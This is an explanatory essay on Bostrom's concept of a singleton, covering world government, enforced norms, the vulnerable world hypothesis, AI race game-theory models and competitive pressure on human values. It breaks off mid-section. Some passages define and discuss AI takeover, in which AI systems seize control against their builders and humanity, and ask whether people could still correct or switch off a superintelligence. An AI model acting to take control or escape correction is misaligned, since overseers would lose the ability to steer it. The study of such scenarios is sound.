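# Singletons without an AI takeover: world government, enforced global norms and rule by aligned AI

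## What is a singleton, and which kinds need no AI takeover?

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency, or something that functions as one, holds the highest authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this use of the word in the 1990s. The present world is multipolar. It has close to two hundred states, several of them with nuclear weapons, and no higher authority can compel the strongest of them. A democratic world government would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far better than humans at practically every intellectual task) that nobody could resist.

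Interest in the idea comes largely from worry about coordination failure, in which each party follows its own incentives and everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Two rival states may each build a dangerous weapon for fear that the other will build it first. Both end up poorer and less safe than if neither had built it, yet neither can safely stop alone. If the weapon is destructive enough, the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the term existential risk for any threat that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition includes a brutal world regime that nobody could ever remove, but not one that fell after ten years, because humanity could recover from it. A singleton might prevent an arms race, but it might also become a permanent regime of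 this kind.

Bostrom used the word singleton broadly, and most of the forms on his lists need no AI takeover. Several need no AI at all. An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against the will of their builders and of humanity at large. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals intended by its legitimate principals, the people entitled to direct it. Many readers now meet the word singleton only in connection with AI takeovers. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) traces the expectation of a singleton to the prospect of an AI that keeps improving itself until it outstrips human civilization, and the newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AI governance*, defines the word as "the single dominant agent".

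### The definition and its two powers

The wording took some years to settle. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a message to a mailing list, described a singleton as a power without external competition, which only physical nature and its own self-imposed standards constrain. Two months later, in another message, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. The usual reference today is Bostrom (2006), *What is a Singleton?*, a note of a few pages that he wrote in 2005 from informal remarks he had published in 2002. There he gives the definition in terms of a single decision-making agency and names two powers that such an agency would have:

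1. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, whether the threat comes from inside or outside.
2. It can effectively control the major features of its domain, among them taxation and the allocation of territory.

Because the 2005 definition mentions internal threats, it excludes a ruler who has no foreign rivals but whom a civil war could topple. The 1998 definition would include that ruler. Both powers are abilities, so an agency can have them and seldom use them. The definition doesn't require permanence, and Bostrom says only that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. But it comes close to implying permanence, because an agency that could prevent *any* threat to its supremacy would fall only if it chose to step down or lost that ability.

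The concept of a singleton is separate from the prediction that one will form. Bostrom's 1998 "singleton thesis" was that a permanent one would form in the fairly near future. By 2005 he had a more cautious "singleton hypothesis", that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, which he thought more likely true than not. Part of his evidence is the historical growth of social organization from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. The trend is real over millennia, but extrapolating it is unreliable because large political units also break up. The breakup of empires is the main reason United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now.

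Bostrom writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. LessWrong's glossary entry *Singleton* even allows for one that destroys civilization when it comes to power.

### The forms, and what makes each an agency

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, lists five forms of singleton: a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance among the strongest powers, a well-meaning superintelligent machine that nobody can resist, and a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. The 2005 note leaves out the alliance and adds a convergence of values and what he calls a transcending upload.

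In a democratic world republic, the agency is the institutions that turn votes into binding decisions. In a world dictatorship, it is the ruler or ruling group and the apparatus that carries out their orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes world government as the union of all humankind under one common political authority, which it says has arguably never existed. A common authority would not be enough to meet Bostrom's test. A world parliament whose member states kept their own armies and could defy it would be a government of sorts, but it could not prevent threats to its supremacy.

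A less familiar kind of singleton is an alliance. Bostrom imagines one as a possible outcome of a long conflict among technologically advanced beings, some of whom can permanently commit to a coalition and prove that they have done so, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. The winning coalition would have no outside competitors and could enforce basic laws on its own members. This enforcement would make it a single agency. Today's military alliances lack it because members can leave and no government can permanently bind its successors.

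A friendly superintelligence would itself be the decision-making agency, provided that, as Bostrom says, nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. No AI takeover need occur if people want it to have this role and build it to do so. The transcending upload is a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom treats its rise to power as a disaster, because the future might then reflect the preferences of one egoist. It seems closer to a dictatorship than to an AI takeover, because the ruler began life as a person.

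The moral code and the convergence of values are the disputable cases. Followers of the code would favour others who follow it, so holding out would become a disadvantage once enough people had joined. Convergence would happen if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. No identifiable person or body decides for the world in either case. Bostrom is aware of this and puts "agency" in quotation marks when he applies it to shared values, explaining that he means it broadly, to include the values and everyone who holds them. He adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour by world society as a whole. His 2004 paper sets a lower bar, requiring only some mechanism or decision procedure that can solve internal coordination problems.

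Shared values may not meet even the lower bar. People who agree about ends can disagree about means, or have no way to decide who does what. Some shared values also set people against one another. If everyone believes in putting their own children first, they share a value in a sense, but they still compete as fiercely as before.

Uniform behaviour can arise without any capacity to choose it. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *The World Forager Elite* that nearly all nations copied the American way of regulating the radio spectrum, which he thinks is a bad one, and kept to it for decades. They did this without a world government, and nobody chose the policy for the world. The convergence also gave nations no way to notice the mistake together and correct it, which an agency should at least be able to do.

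The EA Forum's entry on the term, which cites Bostrom's later book and the philosopher Toby Ord, uses a stricter test that requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. A code made up of prohibitions would have trouble meeting it, because such a code rules things out without pursuing anything, and somebody has to interpret it when a new kind of case comes up. If a court has the final say, the court looks like the agency and the code is merely its law. If nobody does, the followers may split, leaving the world with two codes.

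Bostrom uses the term broadly because, he says, all the forms share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems, and civilizations with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from civilizations without it. That seems a fair reason to give such different structures a common name. But if this ability is essential to being a singleton, then the statement that a singleton would end coordination failures is very nearly true by definition, and it gives no reason to expect the ability in any actual parliament, treaty or code. Anyone who argues for one of these institutions has to show separately that it would work.

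### How much a singleton has to do

A world with a single agency at the top can still be highly varied. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, which contains a huge number of independent people with their own goals, and he allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. In 1998 he corrected another mailing list member, saying that a singleton could keep a "tooth-and-claw" ecology inside itself if it wanted one. A singleton could also be nearly invisible. A superintelligent machine might enforce only background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave daily life alone. It would not have to ban experiments as a precaution, since it could step in later if one turned dangerous.

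In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, diegocaleiro suggested that a singleton might be a specialist, able to hold evolutionary pressures in check and do nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not even sure what it would mean. Another commenter, Sebastian Hagen, made the most helpful distinction, between holding ultimate power and how much of it the holder uses. The specialist would probably not qualify as a singleton under the 2005 definition, because it might have no control over taxation or territory and no way to defend its position. A singleton must therefore be able to do a great deal, even if it does very little. People living under one that rarely uses its power depend on its restraint, or on whatever rules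 its makers built into it.

### Three test cases

Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. The United Nations is still far from being a singleton, because it lacks both of the powers in the definition. It cannot tax anyone and depends on contributions from its members. Its Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of the five permanent members can veto them, and the organization has no forces of its own to overcome a major power. If the five permanent members could somehow bind themselves never to defect, and jointly enforced their decisions on everyone else, the result would begin to resemble Bostrom's stable alliance.

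A dominant superpower is a harder case. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States alone had nuclear weapons. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that draws heavily on Bostrom's book, holds that "quintessentially human considerations" kept the country from using this advantage to create a singleton. That assumes the advantage was big enough. In a comment on Grace's post, JoshuaFox argued that it may have been, because the United States could have struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the enemy was off balance. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, that it had good air defences against bombers, and that losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Lumifer conceded that nobody can test alternate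 history, but the reply makes it hard to take American supremacy for granted. A third commenter, Larks, argued that the United States would probably have declined an even chance of hegemony or destruction. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A state that lets a rival acquire the means to resist it lacks the power to prevent threats to its supremacy, even if there were a few years when it might have seized that power.

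Bostrom says that a government ruling the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Colonies that it effectively controlled would count as part of its domain. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom considers how a singleton that sends out colonists might avoid turning them into rivals. It could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and to pass this desire on to any descendants, or it could delay colonization until it had the technology to secure its own stability.

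### One agency at the top, and humanity in power

Humanity could keep or lose the power to steer its own future, whether or not a single agency stands at the top.

| Who stands at the top? | Does humanity keep the power to steer its future? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | Yes | A democratic world republic whose citizens can replace its leaders and change its goals |
| One agency | No | A world dictatorship that nobody can remove |
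| Several powers | Yes | The present world of independent states |
| Several powers | No | Economic competition that gradually crowds out human beings while nobody rules |

None of these examples involves an AI takeover. The "yes" for the present world needs some qualification, since many people live under governments they cannot change, and humanity as a whole has no procedure for deciding anything. But humanity has not suffered a lasting loss, because regimes fall and policies change. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes the crowding out in the last row. In its scenario, human minds running on computers hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules, because minds that refuse become uncompetitive. The process could end in a rich and complex society that contains no one whose welfare matters. This can happen without a conqueror, and the lack of a singleton does not prevent it.

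A future free of AI takeover could still be a global dictatorship. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. Machines are at most tools in this scenario, but nearly everyone still loses any say over the future, and if the regime is permanent, that loss is an existential catastrophe. The forum essay *Singleton* expresses hope that a single world government would reduce the large risks, but makes an exception for this kind of dictatorship.

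AI could help bring about such a regime without taking over. Bostrom also describes a case in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so that the world comes to reflect the idiosyncratic values of the AI's owners or designers. The AI does what its builders want, so it has not seized control from them. Whether it counts as aligned depends on whether those builders are its legitimate principals, and the rest of humanity would have reason to say that they are not.

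A friendly superintelligence that humanity installs willingly is harder to place in the table. If people can still correct it or switch it off, they have kept the final power, and it is unclear whether the machine is the highest agency or only a tool of whoever controls it. If they cannot, they have given up the power to change their minds, even if the machine always treats them very well.

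## How would a singleton reduce the risk of global catastrophe?

The case for a singleton as a protection against catastrophe starts from coordination failure. In a simple example, two states, A and B, can each build a new weapon. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 10, which measures how well things go for that state overall. If only one builds the weapon, it gets 12 because it can bully its rival, and the rival gets 2. If both build it, each gets 4 because they have spent a great deal of money and now threaten each other. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

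| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A builds | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B refrains, A gets 12 by building and 10 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 4 by building and 2 by refraining. A therefore gains 2 by building whatever B does, which makes building what game theorists call a dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get 4, although both would have got 10 by refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to refrain would not help, because each state would still gain 2 by breaking the promise.

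If an enforcer detects building with probability q and then imposes a penalty F, building reduces a state's expected payoff by qF. Against a rival that refrains, A prefers to refrain if 10 > 12 − qF. Against a rival that builds, A prefers to refrain if 2 > 4 − qF. Both conditions simplify to qF > 2. When this holds, refraining is the dominant strategy, so both states get 10 and the enforcer never has to punish anyone. Each state would be better off than without the enforcer even after contributing any amount less than 6 to fund it.

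Good detection can make up for mild penalties, and harsh penalties can make up for poor detection. If the enforcer catches half of all violations, the penalty F has to exceed 4. If it catches one in ten, F has to exceed 20, twice what a state gets when all goes well. If the enforcer also punishes innocent states with probability p, the condition tightens to (q − p)F > 2, and law-abiding states lose pF on average.

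The penalty is the difficult part in practice. A state that has finished the weapon may be able to fight off any punishment, so the enforcer must find out before then and be stronger than any state it might need to punish. No existing body can do this to a great power. Bostrom lists dangerous arms races first among the problems that a singleton could solve. He also lists a wasteful race to colonise space, harmful evolutionary competition, and the danger that one state or group will use a decisive technological lead against everyone else.

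### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

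1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
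3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The threshold is lower than existential catastrophe because humanity could recover. Bostrom chose it because even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to avoid a disaster of that size. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to believe, but the hypothesis could then be true even if a permanent loss of humanity's potential was unlikely.

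He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and the remedy differs between them.

| Type and example | What goes wrong | Would preventive policing help? | Would global governance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Yes, it is the main remedy | Yes, where some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Hardly, and it could make matters worse | Yes, it is the main remedy |
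| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many actors each do a little damage, which adds up to devastation | Sometimes, though ordinary regulation often suffices | Yes, where states are tempted to leave the effort to others |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresees | No | Not in general |

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" and that no threat would deter them. A larger penalty would not deter somebody who is willing to die, so the police would have to stop such a person before the act. A weapon that is harder to make could also threaten civilization if it were destructive enough.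 If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device in a year, that might not threaten civilization, but it would if they could make a pathogen capable of killing billions. Prevention requires global governance because a single state that declined to monitor its citizens would put every other state at risk.

"Safe first strike" resembles the game at the start of this section. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped to keep the peace because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived largely unharmed, and fear of being struck first might have been enough to start a war. Better domestic policing would not help, because the danger comes from governments. It may even have made past wars bloodier by helping states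 to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A global authority could order all states to dismantle their weapons and then inspect them, or it could keep its own arsenal for use against states that cheat.

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is so sensitive that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single polluter could cause this. He also imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt enough people. But governments can fine polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape, so the hard part is getting every state to impose the rules.

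A singleton offers no general cure for Type-0 disasters, which Bostrom defines as coming from bad luck rather than coordination failure. In his "surprising strangelets" example, named after particles of strange matter, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into such matter. Well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with the experiment too. Physicists have judged the chance of this disaster negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake. In the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

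A singleton could still prevent some accidents. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten years of study to find out whether it would. They might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would get one first. Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability, because rivalry would have led them to take the risk. Under a singleton, they would have had no rival to fear and could have completed the study before deciding whether to test.

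He considers two remedies that don't involve changing policing or governance, and finds both too weak. Stopping technological development altogether would require ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Making people less destructive helps when only a few governments hold the dangerous technology, but does little against "easy nukes", where a few hundred people still intent on destruction would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

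Strictly speaking, the hypothesis supports less than a full singleton. An institution would need to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and resolve the gravest disputes between states, but it would not need to make states cooperate on other matters. Bostrom admits that a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough for this argument. But an institution that could reliably stop the strongest states from arming would already have much of the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy, which is the first power in his definition of a singleton.

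### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides identities until an investigation needs them.

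He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if its cost fell to around 140 US dollars per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be about 1.1 trillion dollars a year. The figure assumes that cameras, data storage and computing become cheaper, and he does not estimate what the system would cost now. He thinks savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it.

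The financial cost does not include the harm caused by errors. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He also concedes that building the system could make oppression more likely, even if governments kept it on standby.

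Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a black ball appears, there may be no time to respond. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain a week later how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or hours to put in place a system that takes years to build. International agreements are also slow. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades, in an arms race that cost well over ten trillion dollars and produced 70,000 warheads at its peak, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol as a contrary example, because states successfully dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government forcing them to. But that problem gave states a weaker incentive to cheat than a decisive military advantage would.

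### Objections to the hypothesis

Bostrom's urn metaphor suggests that inventions appear at random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković doubts that this is realistic, because technologies depend on one another. He proposes that researchers map these dependencies, like the technology trees in strategy games, to identify dangerous technologies in advance and avoid developing them. He argues that policing and governance act only after a dangerous technology has come into view, whereas a map would let people deal with the problem at its source. He intends mapping to add to Bostrom's proposals, not to refute them, but if it worked well, it would weaken the case for global surveillance.

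Bostrom partly anticipates this argument. He allows that people sometimes get clues about a ball's colour before drawing it, and he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He doubts that this would be enough where destruction is permanently easier than defence. States might also ignore the map. If a forbidden line of research promised a military advantage, two rival states would face the game described above, each tempted to pursue the research first. A good map could also help malicious people find what they were looking for, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information. Even so, a rough map might give the world a few more years of warning, which would weaken his case for building the machinery early, since that case depends on warnings being short.

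Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, persecution during China's Cultural Revolution embitters the physicist Ye Wenjie so much that she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has similarly radicalised a significant fraction of the real people who have apocalyptic motives. If he is right, a surveillance state meant to catch such people might also create some of them.

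His main illustration comes from a novel, and he does not estimate the fraction. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many people it would take to cause destruction with a future technology. By the same reasoning, doubling the residual would raise the risk by a similarly small amount. The objection is stronger if one of the embittered people works at a monitoring station.

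### Do rivals need an enforcer?

The hypothesis assumes that rivals under strong pressure will usually fail to restrain themselves. Several models of races to build AI formalize this assumption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they intend the model for other technology races as well. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

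In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have safety level s and one lowers its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en). If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

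The formulas for the other cases are longer, but the pattern is clear from the table, which gives the probability of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in this model, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

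Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when the teams don't know any team's capability. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the runner-up has no reason to compete, so the risk is higher when the race is close.

A team with no rivals would choose full safety, because in this model precautions only slow a team down. If full precautions remove all risk, as the model assumes, this seems to favour a singleton. But a lone project that misunderstood its own technology could still cause a Type-0 disaster. The leading teams could also get the same benefit by merging, and would need a higher authority only to keep out new competitors.

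In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose only once. Real rivals can watch each other and respond, which matters a great deal if the technology endangers everybody. In the earlier example of two states, suppose the weapon also creates a common danger that lowers each state's payoff by 5 if either builds it. Each still gets 10 if neither builds, a lone builder gets 7 and its rival −3, and each gets −1 if both build. Each state now prefers to refrain if the other refrains (10 against 7) but to build if the other builds (−1 against −3). Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, and the states need assurance that the other will refrain more than they need punishment for building.

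*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race of this kind between two firms. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that all competitors would pause too. In the paper's model, when the risk is high enough relative to the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. More openness is therefore generally safer in this model. Armstrong and colleagues found it more dangerous because teams in their model learn how close their competitors are, rather than whether they have stopped, and a close competitor tempts a team to cut corners.

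Trust also matters. If each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

In a second model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can resume development after pausing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing is not. Secrecy about internal progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

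So self-interested rivals can sometimes hold back without an authority above them. The low-risk case is more worrying because the risk never falls while both firms race, so even a small yearly risk eventually ends in disaster. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so a danger that is enormous for humanity may look small to them. An enforcer would be useful there, but a national regulator or a treaty among a few governments could be enough, unless someone beyond their reach could join the race.

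Present rivals may also not be in a prisoner's dilemma at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing to build human-level AI goes against a state's own interest, because it raises several risks for the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race. The paper therefore rejects a payoff matrix in which racing is the dominant strategy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it and should work on safety both alone and with other countries. If they are right about the payoffs, better information might achieve some of what the argument for a singleton relies on force to achieve.

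Getting the payoffs right may not be enough to slow a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they built up a risk for the player who made them, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers attributed unsafe play partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only to a taste for risk. The game was stylised, and nobody knows how well it predicts the behaviour of governments.

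### War, rivalry and cooperation

The argument for a singleton extends beyond weapons and AI. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that a world system of governance would lower the risk of human extinction in three ways. Their term covers anything from a voluntary union of states with strong common institutions to a centralised world state, so not every such system would be a singleton.

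One way a singleton could reduce the risk is by making wars between great powers less frequent. Jebari and Adler think that only such wars are likely to involve enough weapons of mass destruction to threaten human survival. Even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would probably not cause a nuclear winter severe enough to drive humans extinct.

A singleton would also reduce the risk by lessening rivalry in peacetime. Great powers that feel threatened develop dangerous technologies carelessly. The Soviet bioweapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect the same pressure to reduce caution about AI.

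The last route is better cooperation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment, withheld data and spread false claims about each other's vaccines. A world system could tax or sanction states that left the effort to others, and compensate those that did their share. It could also create the trust needed for projects that are dangerous in the wrong hands. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued, for example, that without trustworthy global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction. A world system would also free up some military spending, which totaled $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023, though Jebari and Adler admit that governments might not spend the money on reducing risk.

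One reason to study singletons is to learn whether they could permanently lower the risk of global catastrophe. Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. At that rate, the chance of disaster over ten centuries would be 84 per cent, so a few safe decades would not change the long-term outlook much. Jebari and Adler think a world system would probably reduce most of the risks discussed in the literature, but they say the size of the reduction is hard to predict.

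The argument about war is the most convincing of these, provided that the system actually controls the weapons. A world state that left large arsenals with its provinces might replace the risk of a great-power war with the risk of an equally destructive civil war. Jebari and Adler count only extinction, so they would not count a permanent world tyranny that kept everyone alive, although it would be an existential catastrophe.

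### Ability and wisdom

Bostrom treats the ability to solve global coordination problems as essential to a singleton, so the claim that a singleton could solve them is nearly true by definition. Jebari and Adler similarly define a world system of governance by its effects, including a significantly lower risk of war and much easier cooperation, so two of their three routes to lower risk follow almost directly from the definition. Bostrom is right that effective global governance would make the solution to "safe first strike" trivial, but governance that failed to solve the problem would not count as effective.

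A real argument requires the claim that an actual institution could acquire the ability, which in the two-state game means making qF large enough for every state, including the strongest. Experience with nuclear weapons is discouraging, and the success with the ozone layer shows only that states can cooperate when cheating gains them little. Creating a singleton may also be dangerous. Bostrom warns against trying to do so by force while opponents still have significant power. States that expected a future enforcer to disarm them would have a reason to arm first, so the attempt could start an arms race.

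The argument also depends on the institution using its ability well. A world ruler who could stop every dangerous weapons programme might choose to run one. Without rivals, a ruler has less reason to be reckless, but may still be ignorant, impatient or indifferent to what happens after his death.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates wisdom from power by defining a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a singleton that is patient, understands existential risks and faces no intelligent opposition could start with them and eventually colonise and re-engineer a large part of the reachable universe. Bostrom thinks present-day humanity's technology and intelligence already exceed it. A wise singleton could put off dangerous inventions while it looked for safe ways to become wiser.

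If he is right, humanity already has the tools it needs for a very long future but lacks coordination and wisdom. Unifying the world would supply only the coordination. If the imaginary bomb had a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, a wise singleton would spend the ten years finding out whether it would, but a foolish one, with no enemy to fear, might test it anyway because its ruler wanted to see the explosion, and no other government could stop him.

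## Does protecting human values from competition require a singleton?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how competition could gradually eliminate everything people value while civilization grows richer and more complex. He uses "evolution" to mean the spread of ideas, organisations and digital minds as well as genes. He argues that if evolution would take this course by default, only a singleton could prevent it.

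Bostrom argues that evolution may have produced consciousness, language and science by luck, so its record so far doesn't rule out the danger. If only one in a thousand planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, all such beings would still come from one of those planets, so our existence is weak evidence about the odds. Even a reliable trend could end once technology changes what it takes to succeed.

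### How competition could crowd out human values

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, competition crowds out human minds that run on computers. Such a mind might start by buying arithmetic from a specialist firm, and later use a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to scan its goals and manage its life. Modules that share a standard work together better, so minds come under pressure to standardise as well as to outsource. Bostrom worries that the structures left at the end, however clever, might not be conscious. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans. He admits that a bundle of abilities much like a human mind might be the most efficient arrangement, but he sees no good reason to count on it.

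In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except work. Love, jokes, games and art helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but if they stop being useful, the winners may be minds that work only to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

Bostrom thinks present conditions make both scenarios look less likely than they are. People today don't try to maximise their offspring. If they did, men would donate to sperm banks as often as they could. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations, which depends on couples wanting few children and on children taking years to grow up. A digital mind could copy itself at once, and the copy would already be an adult. If a population of such minds could double in days, no economy could keep up. Average income would fall until most minds could barely afford to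 exist, and any mind that spent anything on leisure would then fall behind.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as forms of display, the way the peacock's tail has. Digital minds may not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities more efficiently than any performance could. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

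Bostrom uses the word "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing, for agents that keep their consciousness and their interest in such things. These agents might die out because their rivals take all their resources, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero. He thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. People who see no great loss when such lives never begin will find it less disastrous.

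### Two remedies, and why one country is not enough

Bostrom sees only two remedies. Society could stop the fitter, non-eudaemonic agents from arising, or it could change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents become fitter.

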